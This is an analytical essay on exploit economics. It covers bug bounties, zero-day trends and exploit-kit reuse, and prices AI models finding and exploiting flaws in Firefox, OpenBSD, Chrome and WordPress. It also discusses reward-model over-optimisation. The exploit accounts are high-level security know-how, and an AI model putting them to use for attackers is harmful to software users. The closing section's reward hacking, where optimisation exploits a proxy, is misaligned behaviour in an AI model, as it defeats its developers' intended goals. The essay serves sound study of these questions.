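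Google still paid a record $17.1 million in 2025, over 40 percent more than in 2024, to more than 700 researchers. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as expecting the total to rise again in 2026, even with smaller payments for individual reports. If the average payment halved and the total stayed level, Google would have to reward twice as many reports.

### What a lower reward means

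The closed programmes are the easiest to interpret. Node.js cut its reward to zero because its funding ended, so the drop does not show that its code became weaker. Google's pause of its open-source programme likewise reflects the work of handling reports, not a change in the software's security.

Google most likely cut its Chrome rewards because ordinary flaws had become cheaper to find. It could find more of them itself, and outsiders with AI tools were reporting more than it could easily handle. Google was probably not trying to save money, since it expected to spend more overall. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company added a $250,000 reward for gaining full administrative control in its cloud.

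Even though the flaws were already in the code, making them easier to find can still weaken software in practice, because attackers can use similar tools. Whether users are worse off depends on whether fixes reach them before attackers find the same flaws. Keverenge reports that GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, has warned that the volume of AI-found flaws has overwhelmed Google and is affecting how it handles Android fixes.

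The October increase is harder to interpret. Google had just fixed over a thousand Chrome bugs, so the easy ones may have been running out. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new focus on complex memory-safety flaws, which fits that explanation. But $500 may instead have been too little to keep good researchers interested. The payments won't show which explanation is right, because Google is applying the new amounts to reports that have been waiting since the end of April. Someone who did the work for an advertised $500 may now receive $2,000. The number of valid reports at each advertised reward would be better evidence.

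Google's maximum reward for a Chrome full chain stayed at $250,000 throughout these changes, even though XBOW showed that a team with an AI model could build one in six days. If other teams begin to claim that reward every few weeks, the cost of attacking Chrome will have fallen substantially without any change in the maximum reward.

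## Counts of real attacks compared with the rise in prices

Higher exploit prices would be good for users if they led to fewer successful attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks succeed, but Google counts the detected zero-days that attackers used before a patch was available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, higher than in earlier years. Crowdfense's top iPhone offer more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, but detected zero-days did not fall over that period.

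The total covers everything from phones to corporate firewalls, and only some of these products have become expensive to attack. Edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, sit between an organisation's network and the internet.

| Target | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of total | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 15 | 17% | Overstates attacks, because one chain uses several zero-days |
| Browsers | Fewer than 9 | Under 10% | Too low, because attackers have become better at hiding |
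| Enterprise products | 43 | 48% | Too low, because it includes edge devices |
| Edge devices alone | 14 | 16% | Too low, because most can't run the usual monitoring software |

Browsers provide the best evidence that hardening works. Their share of the total fell to a record low, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to better defences. The sandbox escapes that researchers found in 2025 also fit that explanation. All of them exploited the operating system or hardware-specific components such as graphics drivers rather than a general flaw in the browser's sandbox, apparently because the sandbox had become harder to break.

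The phone figures are harder to interpret. Google counted 17 zero-days in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, while Crowdfense's top phone prices were the same in 2024 and early 2026. Several chains that researchers found in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities, and researchers recovered more complete chains than before. If they found four chains with two zero-days each in one year and four chains with four each in the next, the count would double from 8 to 16 without any more attacks. A defence that forces attackers to use more exploits can therefore raise the count.

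Better detection also raises the count. If attackers use A zero-days in a year and defenders detect a share d of them, the published count is

count = A × d

A count of 90 detected zero-days could mean that defenders caught 45 percent of the 200 that attackers used, or 60 percent of 150. Attackers used a quarter fewer in the second case, but the count would be the same. A zero-day used against one diplomat also adds as much to the count as one used against thousands of people.

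### How long secret exploits last

A rare set of private records gives some idea of what such counts miss. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined 207 exploits from the 2002 to 2016 records of a private group whose work resembled a government's. More than half of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public.

The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery of the flaw. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The average comes from a fitted curve that assumes the same risk of exposure every year. On that assumption, half the exploits would be gone after

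6.9 × ln 2 ≈ 4.8 years

so the median is about two years shorter than the average.

In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed only 5.7 percent of the flaws in the group's stockpile. Ablon, in a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, gives the figure as 0.87 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. These rates include only rediscoveries that became public, because RAND had no way of knowing whether a rival government had found the same flaw and kept it secret.

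The study found that the median time to turn an exploitable flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. It concluded that labour explains less of the price than the exploit's value to the buyer and the shortage of supply. This is a serious problem for using price as a measure of development cost, although the 22 days exclude the time spent finding the flaw. The sample is also a poor guide to today's phones, since only 14 of the vulnerabilities were in Apple products, compared with 55 in Microsoft's.

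People in the trade disputed the long lifetimes even then. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, puts the average closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. Both estimates may be right, because a seller whose customers use an exploit repeatedly will probably lose it sooner than a group that keeps most of its exploits in reserve.

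More recent RAND work, with data up to August 2022, gives much shorter lifespans. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, estimated medians of 91 days for phones, 179 days for firewalls and similar security products, and 510 days for enterprise network and email systems. The samples were small, with 20, 9 and 10 vulnerabilities respectively.

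The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that exploit lifetimes fell from years to months. The earlier one measured from when the group found a flaw, and allowed for flaws that were still secret. The later one used publicly recorded vulnerabilities, mostly ones that attackers had been caught exploiting, and measured from the last major software release before the discovery. Phone makers release a major version about once a year, so a flaw that had been in the code for ten years might count as a few months old.

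The later study's comparison between product types is more useful because the method was the same throughout. Flaws in enterprise network equipment lasted more than five times as long as flaws in phones, and Tierney and colleagues suggest that attackers therefore need to spend less on exploits for that equipment. Part of the difference may simply be because network equipment has major releases less often.

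### Apple's defences and the attacks that followed

Another test of the price signal is what attackers managed to do after each major defence appeared. Apple gives the dates or software versions for its main defences against memory errors.

| Defence | Introduced | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer authentication | 2018 | Coruna had bypasses for iOS 13 to 17.2.1, and DarkSword had one for iOS 18 |
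| Safer memory allocation in the kernel | iOS 15 | Coruna's kernel exploits reached iOS 17.2.1 |
| Safer memory allocation in apps | iOS 17 | DarkSword took over phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7 |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement | September 2025 | A public exploit in May 2026 got past it on a Mac |

None of the three older defences stopped phone attacks altogether, but they may have made them more expensive. Coruna offers some evidence of this. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists the iPhone software versions that each of Coruna's 23 exploits could attack. One browser exploit covered every version from September 2019 to late 2021, but covering the next two years took four. The developers therefore seem to have gone from using one browser exploit for more than two years to needing a new one about every six months.

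This shorter coverage comes from one kit and could reflect faster patching or a few unlucky discoveries. Still, it measures the work of keeping access to a phone more directly than a price list does.

Memory Integrity Enforcement, Apple's memory-tagging system, is the largest recent change. It stops overflows from one block of memory into the next. It also changes a block's tag when a program reuses the block, so an attacker's old reference will usually crash the program. The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Overflows that stay within a single block can still get through, but Apple says these are very rare and seldom useful for a complete attack.

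Apple's own attack team failed to get old exploit chains past the new protection. Neither of the 2026 kits shows whether real attackers have done better, because the first iPhones with the protection came with iOS 26, and both kits target older software. Coruna works only on software from 2023 or earlier, and DarkSword supports only versions of iOS 18.

The security firm Calif, with help from an AI model, produced the first public kernel exploit to survive the protection. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, a blog post that quotes the firm's announcement, describes a chain of two vulnerabilities that gives an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Apple took five years to build the protection, and according to ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026), three people got past it in five days. But the attacker must already be running code on the Mac, so the exploit matches only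 the last part of a chain used to attack a phone. It doesn't show what a remote attack on a protected iPhone would cost.

Broker prices barely changed in response to the new defence. Crowdfense's top iPhone offer was the same in early 2026, after the protected phones had gone on sale. If the offer measured how hard the newest iPhone was to attack, it should have risen, unless the protection added very little. More likely, Crowdfense had not updated its list, or its customers were content with exploit chains for the many older iPhones still in use. Apple doubled its own top reward in November 2025, but it chose that amount itself.

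### Old chains in new hands

When Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement, it said that the only system-level iPhone attacks it saw in the wild came from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars and targets very few people. By the end of that year, the criminals using Coruna were attacking anyone, anywhere, who visited their sites with a suitable iPhone. *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (Underhill, 2026) puts the number of compromised phones in the thousands.

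The criminals needed no new exploits. The entry exploit that Google first captured from a surveillance vendor's customer in February 2025 used a flaw that Apple had patched in January 2024. Two of the kit's other exploits used flaws from Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the security firm Kaspersky had exposed in 2023. The attack code stayed the same when the kit passed to new users, but the criminals' version ended by running software that searched for wallet passwords and bank details.

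iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) says that the United States built the kit and that someone later leaked or stole it and resold it, though Google does not know how it changed hands. Either way, the criminals almost certainly didn't pay what five new iPhone chains would cost. If they paid $100,000, to invent a figure, and infected 5,000 phones, the exploits cost them $20 per victim. A new chain at Crowdfense's top price of $7 million would have cost $1,400 per victim.

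DarkSword also spread among several users, although Google names no criminal group among them. Google found that customers of a Turkish surveillance vendor, the group behind the fake Snapchat page, and the suspected Russian spies who had earlier used Coruna were all using the chain. Some of these users evidently did not understand it, so an attacker can evidently run a chain like this without the skill to build one. The Snapchat group's loader sent the wrong exploit to some phones because it ignored the result of its own version check. In the Russian group's copy, Google found a comment suggesting that whoever adapted the code wasn't sure whether one part was still necessary.

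The price of a new chain therefore indicates, at most, how well protected people are if their phones are fully updated. Suppose one iPhone in twenty runs software that an old kit can attack. A new defence could double the cost of attacking the other nineteen without making that one any safer. Apple could protect its owner more by getting them to install an update than by adding another defence to the newest phone.

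Old kits can also make new chains cheaper to build, even if brokers' prices keep rising. Coruna contained unpublished techniques for getting past Apple's defences, and its later owners can combine these with newly discovered flaws instead of starting from nothing.

### Cheaper ways in

An attacker who finds phones too expensive can look for the same information elsewhere. On the Crowdfense list, a top iPhone chain costs as much as 70 firewall exploits. If the phone flaw lasts 91 days and the firewall flaw 179, the medians in the later RAND study, the gap per day of use is

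70 × 179/91 ≈ 138

to one. This is very rough, because those lifetimes start with a software release and not with a purchase. But a spy who wants a company's documents has a strong reason to attack its firewall instead of its director's phone.

The counts are consistent with such a shift. Enterprise products accounted for 43 zero-days in 2025, up from 36 the year before, and about half of the 43 were in security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-days that Google linked to state espionage groups targeted such products. In September 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant teams published advice on attacks then under way against Citrix network devices.

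Higher prices for phone exploits didn't necessarily cause the rise in enterprise attacks. Companies have bought more enterprise equipment, and many of its flaws are basic mistakes, such as failing to check what a user types. Attackers might have turned to it even if phones had remained easy to break into. They also can't always switch targets. A government that wants to listen to a dissident's conversations gains little by breaking into a corporate firewall, so more expensive phone exploits may give dissidents real protection.

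Attackers can also settle for less than complete control of a phone. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious image files that exploited a single flaw in Samsung's software for reading pictures. The service that opened the images had no sandbox of its own and lacked defences such as pointer authentication, so one exploit gave the attackers every photo and video in the phone's shared media library without a full chain. Someone tracking the price of complete control would have missed this cheaper attack.

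N-days make attacks cheaper still. An exploit for a SonicWall remote-access device combined one zero-day with two flaws the company had already patched. SonicWall had released one of those patches without a public notice, so some owners may not have known they needed it. Google also finds that groups linked to China are sharing exploits more readily and that the time between disclosure and widespread attacks is shrinking. Attacks that exploit flaws after disclosure do great harm, but they aren't included in a count of zero-days.

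Attacks on suppliers can reach many victims at once. In 2025, hackers linked to China broke into technology companies and stole internal material that may have included source code. They could use this material to look for flaws in products that the companies' customers use. Stolen source code would make later exploits cheaper to produce, but the saving would not appear in exploit price lists.

The evidence that attackers have shifted from exploits to stolen passwords, the obvious substitute, is weak. Exploits are the most common way in among the break-ins Mandiant investigates, ahead of stolen passwords and phishing. Those exploits include n-days, and Mandiant's clients are mostly organisations, so the finding is limited evidence about phones. It does suggest that expensive phone chains haven't made exploits in general too costly to use.

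Attackers other than a few rich governments can also still get zero-days, despite the high prices. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Google also linked nine to groups that were probably or certainly motivated by money, up from five in 2024. One of these groups exploited at least one flaw in Oracle's business software weeks before a patch existed, then sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations. According to SecurityWeek, Google attributed fewer than half of the year's zero-days to anyone, so these comparisons could change if Google identified more of the attackers.

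### What a fixed budget buys

If a buyer's budget stays the same, higher prices should at least mean fewer exploits. A leaked American budget allows a rough calculation. Gellman and Nakashima (2013), in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*, report that the National Security Agency set aside $25.1 million that year for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. At Forbes's 2012 maximum for an iPhone exploit, that would have bought

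$25.1 million ÷ $250,000 ≈ 100

At Crowdfense's 2024 price for a zero-click chain, it would buy

$25.1 million ÷ $7 million ≈ 3.6

or three chains, with about $4 million left over.

The calculated fall from 100 exploits to three has several weaknesses as a measure of phone security. Part of the fall comes from comparing an unspecified iPhone exploit with a zero-click chain. At Crowdfense's price of $3.5 million, the same money would buy seven one-click chains. An agency would also have to pay the broker's markup. The agency needed exploits for computers, routers and firewalls as well as phones, and nothing suggests that it planned to buy 100 iPhone exploits. Inflation has reduced the value of the 2013 budget, and the agency may have increased its budget since then.

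The $25.1 million may have been only part of the purchasing budget. The Atlantic Council's *US Spy Agencies Mounted 231 Offensive Cyber-Operations in 2011, Documents Show* reproduces a passage that describes the purchases as "additional". According to the same passage, the agency designed most of its own implants, the software it leaves on a machine to keep control. The purchases were equivalent to less than 4 percent of the $651.7 million cost of the programme for breaking into foreign networks.

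A later estimate suggests what a smaller buyer might need. Tierney and colleagues modelled a US Marine Corps programme that had to keep at least five cyber weapons working at all times. They estimated a cost of $125 million to $375 million over five years, or

$25 million to $75 million a year

The cheapest case would use up the National Security Agency's entire 2013 purchasing figure. The model's costs are order-of-magnitude guesses and cover implants and other tools as well as exploits. But unlike the simple division, the model includes the cost of replacing weapons after software updates.

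Even if an agency really could afford fewer exploits, its spying might not fall much. In 2011 the National Security Agency had implants on 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448 of them, about 12 percent. Gellman and Nakashima explain that the agency needed people to operate the compromised machines by remote control, and even a staff of 1,870 could not keep up. The agency responded with an automated system that could manage millions of implants, which would let it spy on far more machines without buying more exploits.

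## What it costs AI systems to find and exploit software flaws

Exploit firms rarely reveal what their failed attempts cost. An AI system's attempts are easier to price because developers charge for every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A researcher can run the same attempt many times and add up the cost, including the failures. The researcher also knows the exploiter, the target and the budget, having chosen all three.

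*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes a January test in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to turn a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, into working exploits. Each agent got ten runs, at about $30 per run with Opus 4.5, which was more than enough for every task except the hardest. For most tasks, an attacker who already knew of the flaw and had access to that model would therefore have needed at most $300. This figure excludes Heelan's time and the cost of finding the flaw.

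### Searching Firefox and OpenBSD

In early 2026, the AI developer Anthropic spent two weeks searching Firefox for security flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. It scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes the browser. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 as high severity. The model flagged a memory error after twenty minutes, and by the time Anthropic's staff had checked and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

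The acceptance rate was 20 percent because most of the reports described bugs that weren't security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 reports described real bugs, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100.

Anthropic then asked the model to exploit the flaws it had found. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, and Firefox's normal defences would have stopped them.

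In April, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They had the model focus on a different file in each run, starting with those most likely to contain flaws, and used another copy to discard trivial reports. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings.

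The most serious flaw was 27 years old, and the run that found it cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would find the flaw.

### From a finding to a usable exploit

Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean between 24 and 48 findings, which puts the cost of each at no more than

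$20,000 ÷ 48 ≈ $417 to $20,000 ÷ 24 ≈ $833

Nobody could buy a usable exploit for that amount. Even the most serious of the OpenBSD flaws only lets an attacker crash a machine, so spending the full $20,000 apparently produced no way to take one over.

To show what such figures leave out, Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search into five parts:

total cost = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating reports, mostly tokens and computing. C_V is the cost of validating them, which includes reproducing each flaw and removing duplicates. C_I is the cost of proving impact, for example by building an exploit. C_R covers preparing a fix and its tests, and C_T covers the maintainers' work in prioritising, reviewing and releasing it. If a search produces N reports, a share s are genuine vulnerabilities and a share e of those are exploitable, then

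cost per exploitable flaw = (C_G + C_V + C_I) ÷ (N × s × e)

The $417 to $833 range covers only C_G, divided by reported findings that might not all be vulnerabilities.

Validation can cost as much as the search. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each of the 112 Firefox reports took an expert between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour. The total is then between

112 × 0.5 × $100 = $5,600 and 112 × 2 × $250 = $56,000

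Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search, so the estimate uses an illustrative range of $5,000 to $20,000. At the upper ends of the search and validation ranges, validation costs nearly three times as much as the search.

The following example uses values from within those ranges. If the search cost $10,000 and each report took an hour to check at $150 an hour, each accepted vulnerability cost

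($10,000 + $16,800) ÷ 22 ≈ $1,218

Adding the $4,000 of exploit attempts and dividing by the two successes gives

($10,000 + $16,800 + $4,000) ÷ 2 = $15,400

per crude exploit, still without a way out of the sandbox.

These figures may overstate the cost of validating memory errors, because automatic tools can detect them reliably as a program runs. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a login check that someone can skip, have no equally reliable test. Who does the checking also matters. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without validating each one, which moved much of the work to Mozilla's engineers.

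Attackers avoid C_R and C_T because they don't need to write patches or persuade maintainers to accept them. But they have to make the exploit reliable and keep it working, and the model doesn't include those costs. *What Is a Bug Worth?* gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. That is $2.4 million a year, far more than any of the AI costs here.

Pesoli and Cavallaro have ties to Bynario, and Errico works at Vanta. Both are security companies and may benefit if customers believe finding flaws is the cheap part of the job. The basic point holds regardless of these ties, but the hours and wages are assumed rather than measured.

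### A full Chrome chain for $40,000

The closest thing to a measured cost of building a full chain comes from XBOW, the company that claimed Google's top Chrome reward. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that one XBOW researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built a Chrome full chain in six days in August, using AI agents that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The chain combined three flaws and could run code on a Windows computer when the user loaded a web page. The AI charges came to about $40,000.

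Google's $250,000 reward was about six times that, and Crowdfense's top offer for a desktop Chrome chain, $1.5 million, is nearly 38 times as much. But the charges cover only the final six days. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. The researchers also chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. When Google turned out to know about one of the flaws already, XBOW replaced it with a spare it had prepared.

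A rough calculation shows how much the earlier work matters. Suppose a researcher costs $25,000 a month and four people worked on XBOW's first chain. Their pay for two months would be

4 × 2 × $25,000 = $200,000

before any AI charges. The August chain needed about a week of one person's time, or roughly $6,000, plus the $40,000. Each further chain might therefore cost about $46,000, but a newcomer would have to spend several times as much to get that far.

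Even so, production costs seem to have fallen a great deal. Dolan-Gavitt says that before AI models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build a Chrome chain. At the same rate of pay, that would cost $600,000 to $900,000, so the August chain cost over 90 percent less. XBOW benefits from a dramatic comparison, though Google did confirm the flaws.

The security firm Calif took longer to develop a Chrome exploit chain that used five flaws. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that the work took three months part-time, used AI models from three companies, and earned $117,000 in rewards.

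Less protected software is much cheaper to attack. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the firm Searchlight Cyber had a version of the same OpenAI model look for a way to run code on WordPress sites without logging in. The model found one in just over ten hours for about $25, whereas XBOW's AI bill was 1,600 times as large.

Since the exploiters were similar, much of that gap probably comes from Chrome's extra layers of defence. The exact ratio is unreliable, because it compares only two successes and Searchlight Cyber may have been lucky. Still, it is a better measure of how hard the two programs are to attack than a broker's prices are, because the cost of running the AI doesn't depend on how much customers want a Chrome exploit.

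### New models on old flaws

The cost of attacking one program can also fall while the program stays exactly the same. Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox exploit test with Mythos Preview, using the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, again without the sandbox. Even if the new test cost five times as much as the old one, or $20,000, each exploit would have cost

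$20,000 ÷ 181 ≈ $110

instead of $2,000. The code under test had not become weaker between the two tests. In fact, Mozilla had already fixed all of these flaws in version 148, so people with the current browser were safer than before. The lower cost came entirely from a stronger exploiter.

Other tests show the same trend. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes repeated attempts to find one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine with publicly available AI models. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports Anthropic's results across four generations of Claude models for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency.

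| Target | Earlier result | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts | 181 exploits | Carlini and colleagues |
| One critical V8 flaw | Not found after 25 hours and $350 | Found for $43 in July and $4.24 in September | Xint |
| Smart contracts | Tokens per exploit with the oldest model | 70.2 percent fewer with the newest | BlockEden.xyz |

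The smart contract result means that the same number of tokens yields about 3.4 times as many exploits. The V8 result is larger, a tenfold fall in two months, but it is weaker evidence because Xint sells automated flaw-finding and already knew the flaw was there. Pesoli and colleagues argue that finding a known flaw again is a poor guide to the cost of finding new ones, because the person running the test knows what counts as success and may have pointed the model at the right part of the program. Someone looking for new flaws also has to pay for searching code that has none.

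It is hard to know how much a new model has added without giving earlier models the same test. Epoch AI notes that, although many companies praised Mythos Preview, earlier models might have found some of the same flaws if someone had run them on the same code.

VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes a test by Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron. The exploit targeted an outdated version of Chrome's underlying software and took $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of his guidance. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes how, three months later, a newer model attacked a recent version of Chrome with little help. Chrome's defences had presumably improved between the two versions, but the models had improved more. The comparison is loose, since the later exploit covered only the process that handles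 web pages.

### Defences that held

Tests with a known exploiter can also show that hardening works. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's most privileged process. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each flaw separately. When it later had AI models search for escapes, its logs showed many attempts by the same route, and the lock stopped them.

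Results on the Linux kernel were more mixed. Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues credit this to the kernel's layers of defence. Mythos Preview did build several exploits that gave full control to someone who could already run programs on the machine.

The model also exploited flaws that were already public. From a list of 100, it picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts succeeded. Carlini and colleagues describe two of the exploits in detail. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Both depend on a permission that most well-protected machines don't grant.

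Carlini and colleagues suggest that AI will weaken defences that make an attack tedious more than those that put up a hard barrier, such as stopping a program from running data as code. A model can work through tedious steps quickly. If this is right, a defence that once added three months of skilled work might add only a few hundred dollars of computing, so its value would depend heavily on who was attacking.

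### Defenders with the same tools

Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423, including 180 of high severity, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 150. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether a bug is exploitable before fixing it, and many of the sandbox escapes assume that the attacker already controls the process that handles web pages.

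More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. If each of the 271 bugs cost $833 to find (the upper figure from the OpenBSD search) and took an engineer one day to fix, at $1,200 a day, finding them would cost about $226,000 and fixing them about $325,000. Cheaper models would reduce only the cost of finding bugs, unless they also helped fix them.

SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that AI models now draft candidate fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities. Google also finds that fuzzing, an older way of searching for bugs, remains especially good at exposing those that involve distant parts of the code.

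Repairs have not kept up with discovery. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities in important software. It says progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. As of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found.

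AI lowers costs for attackers as well as defenders, and a patch can help attackers locate the flaw it fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. If an attacker can turn a published fix into an exploit in half a day, people who wait a month to update will be exposed for most of that month. Many users may therefore remain at risk even if defenders find more flaws than attackers do.

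### Have exploits become cheaper to buy?

There is a good argument that AI should lower exploit prices. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that a shortage of expert attention has protected much software, especially unglamorous programs that no top researcher wanted to study. AI makes that attention almost free. If many more teams can build exploits, competition should bring prices down towards the lower cost of production.

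Exploits may also be worth less to their buyers. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) calls a zero-day a "half-day" if it is in software that AI models now search heavily. A buyer has to assume that someone else will soon find the same flaw. Some customers may decide that they can produce their own exploits with AI. D'Antoine runs Margin Research, a security firm that works on the offensive side of the industry, so she has little reason to understate the value of its products. She expects the market to swing between too many exploits and too few, rather than exploits simply falling in value.

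Competition might eventually bring the cost of finding flaws close to their value, and the two were already close in a search of smart contracts. Searching 2,849 recently released contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and turned up two unknown flaws. An attacker could have used them to take $3,694, for a profit of $218, or about 6 percent. Two flaws are too few to establish a pattern, but the gap between cost and value was much smaller than the one for Chrome.

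Others expect prices to split by quality. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues that a flaw anyone can find by asking a public model has almost no value, while flaws that only one party can find become more valuable. *What Is a Bug Worth?* also describes the market as dividing into a small premium tier and a large cheap one. It adds that AI helps experts most on the hardest targets, and notes that elite human teams built the top three systems in a 2025 US government contest for automated flaw-finding. Pesoli and colleagues expect weak reports to lose value while complete exploit chains remain a separate, expensive product.

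Vlcek's firm, AISLE, sells a tool that it says can find the rare flaws. As price evidence, he cites the rise in brokers' top offers since 2016, but the highest offer, $9 million, dates from 2024, before any of the AI results described here, so it can't show how the market responded to them.

Bug bounties fit the idea of a split somewhat better. In 2026, Google cut many ordinary Chrome rewards but kept its maximum for a full exploit chain, and Xint now describes vulnerability reports as commoditized. But defenders set these prices, and Google has since reversed some of the cuts.

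There is almost no evidence of private-market prices since Mythos Preview and XBOW's chain. Crowdfense's early 2026 price list came out before both, and the latest recorded sale, by Peter Williams, was in June 2025. Prices for easily found flaws have probably fallen, but it is still unknown whether AI has made full chains cheaper to buy.

Advertised prices could even rise while production costs fall. In the earlier example of a $2 million chain paid for in instalments, the team could expect $1.476 million before the middleman's cut. If AI-assisted searches doubled the quarterly risk of a patch from 20 to 40 percent, the expected payment would be

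$0.5 million × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) = $1.088 million

A broker would have to advertise about $2.7 million to offer the team as much as before. If exploits also became cheaper to build, the team might accept less, and the two effects could cancel out. The advertised price would then stay at $2 million even though both the cost of building a chain and its expected life had changed a lot.

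## Experiments on how hard a reward proxy is to exploit

XBOW could report the AI charges for its Chrome chain because it had paid them. Developers who train models against a reward proxy have similar records of how many attempts the model made and how much computing it used, but they seldom publish a cost. Most experiments report either how hard a developer can optimise against a proxy before the proxy fails, or how often models cheat before and after a repair. Some of these results can be converted into costs with simple arithmetic.

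### How much optimisation a reward model can take

A reward model is an AI model that scores another model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then use its scores as a reward proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as developers push harder for high scores.

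Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the results against the gold model.

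The simpler of the two methods is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answers improve at first because the proxy is roughly right. Eventually the search finds answers that the proxy overrates, and the gold score falls. For example, a proxy that has learned to favor longer answers might keep choosing longer ones after the extra length has stopped helping.

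Gao and colleagues measured how far this selection moves the model from its original behaviour using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the chosen answers follow the same distribution as the model's ordinary ones, and it rises as the selection favours answers that the model would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

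They took the square root of this as their distance, d, and found that the gold score closely followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β)

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where KL is 4, and best-of-n sampling reaches it with about 147 answers. A better proxy that lowers β to 0.2 moves the peak to d = 2.5, which takes about 1,407 answers to reach. At a hypothetical price of one cent per answer, reaching the peak would cost $14.07 per question instead of $1.47.

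Reducing β by a fifth therefore makes the proxy withstand nearly ten times as much sampling, but raises the best achievable gold score, α²/(4β), by only 25 percent. Measuring only the quality of the answers would miss how much harder the proxy had become to over-optimise.

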